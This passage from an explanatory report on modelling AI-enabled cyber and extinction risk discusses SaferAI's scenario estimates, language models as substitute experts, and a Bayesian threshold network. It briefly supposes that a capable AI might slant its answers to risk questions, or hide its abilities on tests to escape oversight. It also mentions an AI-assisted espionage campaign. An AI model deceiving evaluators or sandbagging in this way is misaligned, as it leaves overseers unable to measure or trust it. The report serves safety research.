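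The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best systems of October 2025, which have since been surpassed. The second was a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. At the first level, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs increased the most. At the second level, the estimates were significantly higher still. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

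Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, which were espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But part of the fall came from how it gave its ranges. For quantities such as damage, the researchers calculate the average as

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $21 million, with an average of $5 million. If the estimate with AI is most likely $3 million, with a range of $2 million to $4 million, the average is $3 million. The most likely damage has risen by half, but the average has fallen because the new range leaves out the very expensive attacks. The language model often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one like this. The same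 mistake would be much worse in a study of extinction, where nearly all the risk may come from the unlikely end of a range.

All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on any one of them would leave most of that uncertainty. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no such limit.

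People whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range, since the others may know something they don't. Only some of the experts did this. The correlation between the width of a person's ranges and their distance from the group varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and the hardest tasks.

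### Language models as substitute experts

Both the human experts and the language model made estimates for the ransomware scenario for small firms. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, their product would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

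Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, but if the humans were right about this scenario, the language model's results for the other eight are probably too low. The answers from the model's five invented experts varied less than the humans' answers did, but this is only weak evidence of accuracy, because the same model produced them all. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task than for an easier one. This is inconsistent, because under the question's assumptions an AI able to do the harder task could also do the easier one.

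Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues were divided on using language models in place of human experts. Many were interested because few people understand both AI and a particular danger well, and their time is expensive. Others worried that nobody has shown the models' estimates to be accurate. It is also circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is, and a capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers.

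A language model used to estimate extinction risk was probably trained on published estimates such as Ord's, so its answer may simply repeat them. A panel that saw both the model's answer and the published estimates would then count the same opinions twice. It seems safer to use language models to draft variables or look for inconsistent answers than to let them fill in the final table.

### A network for setting thresholds

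AI companies have published safety frameworks that set thresholds for adding safeguards, but many of these depend on vague phrases such as "significant assistance". Most are also yes-or-no tests of what a system can do, and don't measure how likely harm is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose replacing these tests with a Bayesian network. For each threshold, it would give the probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, based on AI abilities, attackers' behaviour, defences and the conditions in which people use the system. The network would not determine how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

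The network should also support analyses that SaferAI's cannot. An analyst could enter an outcome and work back to its probable causes, as with the industrial controller, or strengthen a defence and see how much the risk falls. SaferAI's models describe attackers in detail but leave out how defenders would respond to AI.

To update the network, the analyst treats each expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of observations, then adds the real ones. Suppose an expert gives a type of attack a 20% chance of success, and the analyst counts this as 2 successes in 10 attempts. If tests then find 6 successes in 10 attempts, the new estimate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the analyst had counted the opinion as 18 successes in 90 attempts, the new estimate would be only 24%. The choice of weight matters less as data accumulate, except for events that cannot be observed, where it always matters.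 Jackson and colleagues add that someone must also review the diagram regularly, because new kinds of attack may need new variables.

They illustrate the approach with a case study of phishing with AI, in which they break findings about the threat into measurable variables. The case study shows how one might build such a network, but not that its probabilities would be accurate. No data exist on when a risk becomes intolerable, so they suggest several indirect tests for future research. Specialists could judge whether the diagram makes sense, and analysts could compare its results with those of exercises in which testers try to make an AI system do harm. In the most demanding test, researchers would enter only what people knew before a real incident and check whether the network predicted it. They could use an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried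 out 80–90% of the tactical work.

### Open problems with both designs

Jackson and colleagues compare the two designs in the workshop paper. SaferAI's scenarios are better suited to choosing precautions, because they show which steps attackers find hardest and how AI might make those steps easier. The Berkeley network is designed to determine whether a system has crossed a threshold. Participants generally expected the field to need several models, since one built for both purposes might serve neither well.

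A risk estimate that will be compared with a threshold should also err on the high side. A low total from nine scenarios is weak evidence that a system is safe enough to release, because other routes to harm would add to that total. There is no agreed way to tell how many scenarios are enough. Even in cybersecurity, which has detailed lists of known attacks, coverage is partial.

Dependence between the factors is another unresolved problem. Most current models assume independence, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. The number of pairs that might be related rises quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Representing every link would require many more estimates, and these could be uncertain enough to make the model worse.

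Analysts can respond by building several imperfect models and comparing them. If the models give different estimates of the total harm but the same ranking of precautions, a decision-maker can still use the ranking. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those with better records. Models of extinction have no such records, so an analyst would have to weight them equally or by judgement.

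The workshop paper also attributes much of the need for elicitation to the limits of existing tests. A benchmark shows whether an AI can do a task under controlled conditions, but an expert has to guess what this means for attacks on real organisations. Better tests would reduce this guesswork. For example, in a controlled trial, novices attempt a task with or without AI, and researchers measure how much the AI helps. They can compare the results with the experts' estimate for that step before adding the results to the model.

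Such trials can check parts of a model, but nobody can check the whole model against catastrophes that have not happened. Researchers can test whether the ranking of factors changes when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking suggests that errors in the inputs matter less, though the model could be wrong in the same way each time. Participants also wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption, so that a new AI system or a reported incident would prompt them to revise the estimates it affects.

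### How much of this works for extinction

SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues believe it could also be used for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. These dangers have more to do with extinction than ransomware does, but each step has less to rely on as the outcome becomes more severe:

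| Step | Cyber misuse | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | Past attacks show which kinds are common | Past events show only how some of the disasters might begin |
| Baseline without AI | Incident records and case studies | Records for some early steps, such as laboratory infections and false nuclear alarms, but none for the deaths of the last survivors |
| Measuring AI ability | Benchmarks for some of the skills attackers need | Benchmarks for some of the skills needed to cause a disaster, but none for how survivors would cope |
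| Elicitation | Specialists who know real attacks | Specialists on the early steps, but nobody with experience of the last one |
| Checking results | Attack reports and controlled trials | Possible only for the early steps |

The first serious obstacle is finding a baseline. SaferAI estimates how much AI adds to an existing risk, but the risk of losing control over AI wouldn't exist without AI. Similarly, if nobody currently attempts a certain kind of attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Experts then have to estimate the risk itself, which is harder than estimating a change. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the baseline. Luca Righetti has estimated how much the chance of an epidemic would rise if AI helped more people make a dangerous pathogen, but an epidemic is far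 less severe than extinction.

The harm calculation also needs to change. Sampling in SaferAI's models gives a range for the average yearly harm, not for the harm in any particular year. An average of 100 million dollars could mean losing that much every year, or a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing 100 billion. Only the second pattern resembles extinction, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such rare extremes separately. To estimate extinction risk, an analyst could replace damage with the probability that nobody survives. Suppose the other factors give a 1% yearly chance of a global catastrophe, and experts put the chance that it leaves no survivors between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000. The yearly extinction risk would then be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, and better data on attackers would hardly narrow that range.

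A model of extinction would also have to drop two of the method's simplifications. SaferAI sets the leak term, which allows for causes nobody has listed, to zero. In a model of extinction, this would remove part of the residual, which made up 40% of the total in the earlier invented example. The method also assumes that benchmark scores show what an AI can do. If testers fail to bring out its full ability, or the AI hides it, all the estimates linked to those scores will be too low together. Murray and colleagues think this possibility could outweigh every other input. It would matter most for loss of control, since an AI trying to escape oversight would have a reason to do badly on the tests.

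Incidents and near misses could supply some of the missing data, but records of them are poor. AI developers have reasons to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures, and incident databases often don't record whether AI was involved. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for people who report problems in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation. Analysts would have to allow for changes in reporting, because a better system would record more near misses even if the danger stayed the same.

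An invented example shows how much such records could help. Suppose a disaster requires four failures in a row. Over ten years, people report 20 incidents in which the first two failures occurred. Two of these led to the third failure, and neither led to the fourth. The third failure therefore happens about once every five years. But two cases provide very little evidence about the probability of the fourth. Even if it were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that both incidents stopped at the third. With a uniform prior, the mean estimate for the fourth failure is 25%, which implies a disaster about every 20 years. If a panel of experts instead puts it at 0.1%, the model implies one about every 5,000 years.

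The reports would still be useful, because they show that the panel should concentrate on the fourth failure. They might also show what stopped the two incidents that came closest. For extinction, the corresponding step is from a global catastrophe to the death of every survivor. No disaster in recorded history has brought humanity to that step, so there are no near misses from which to estimate its probability.
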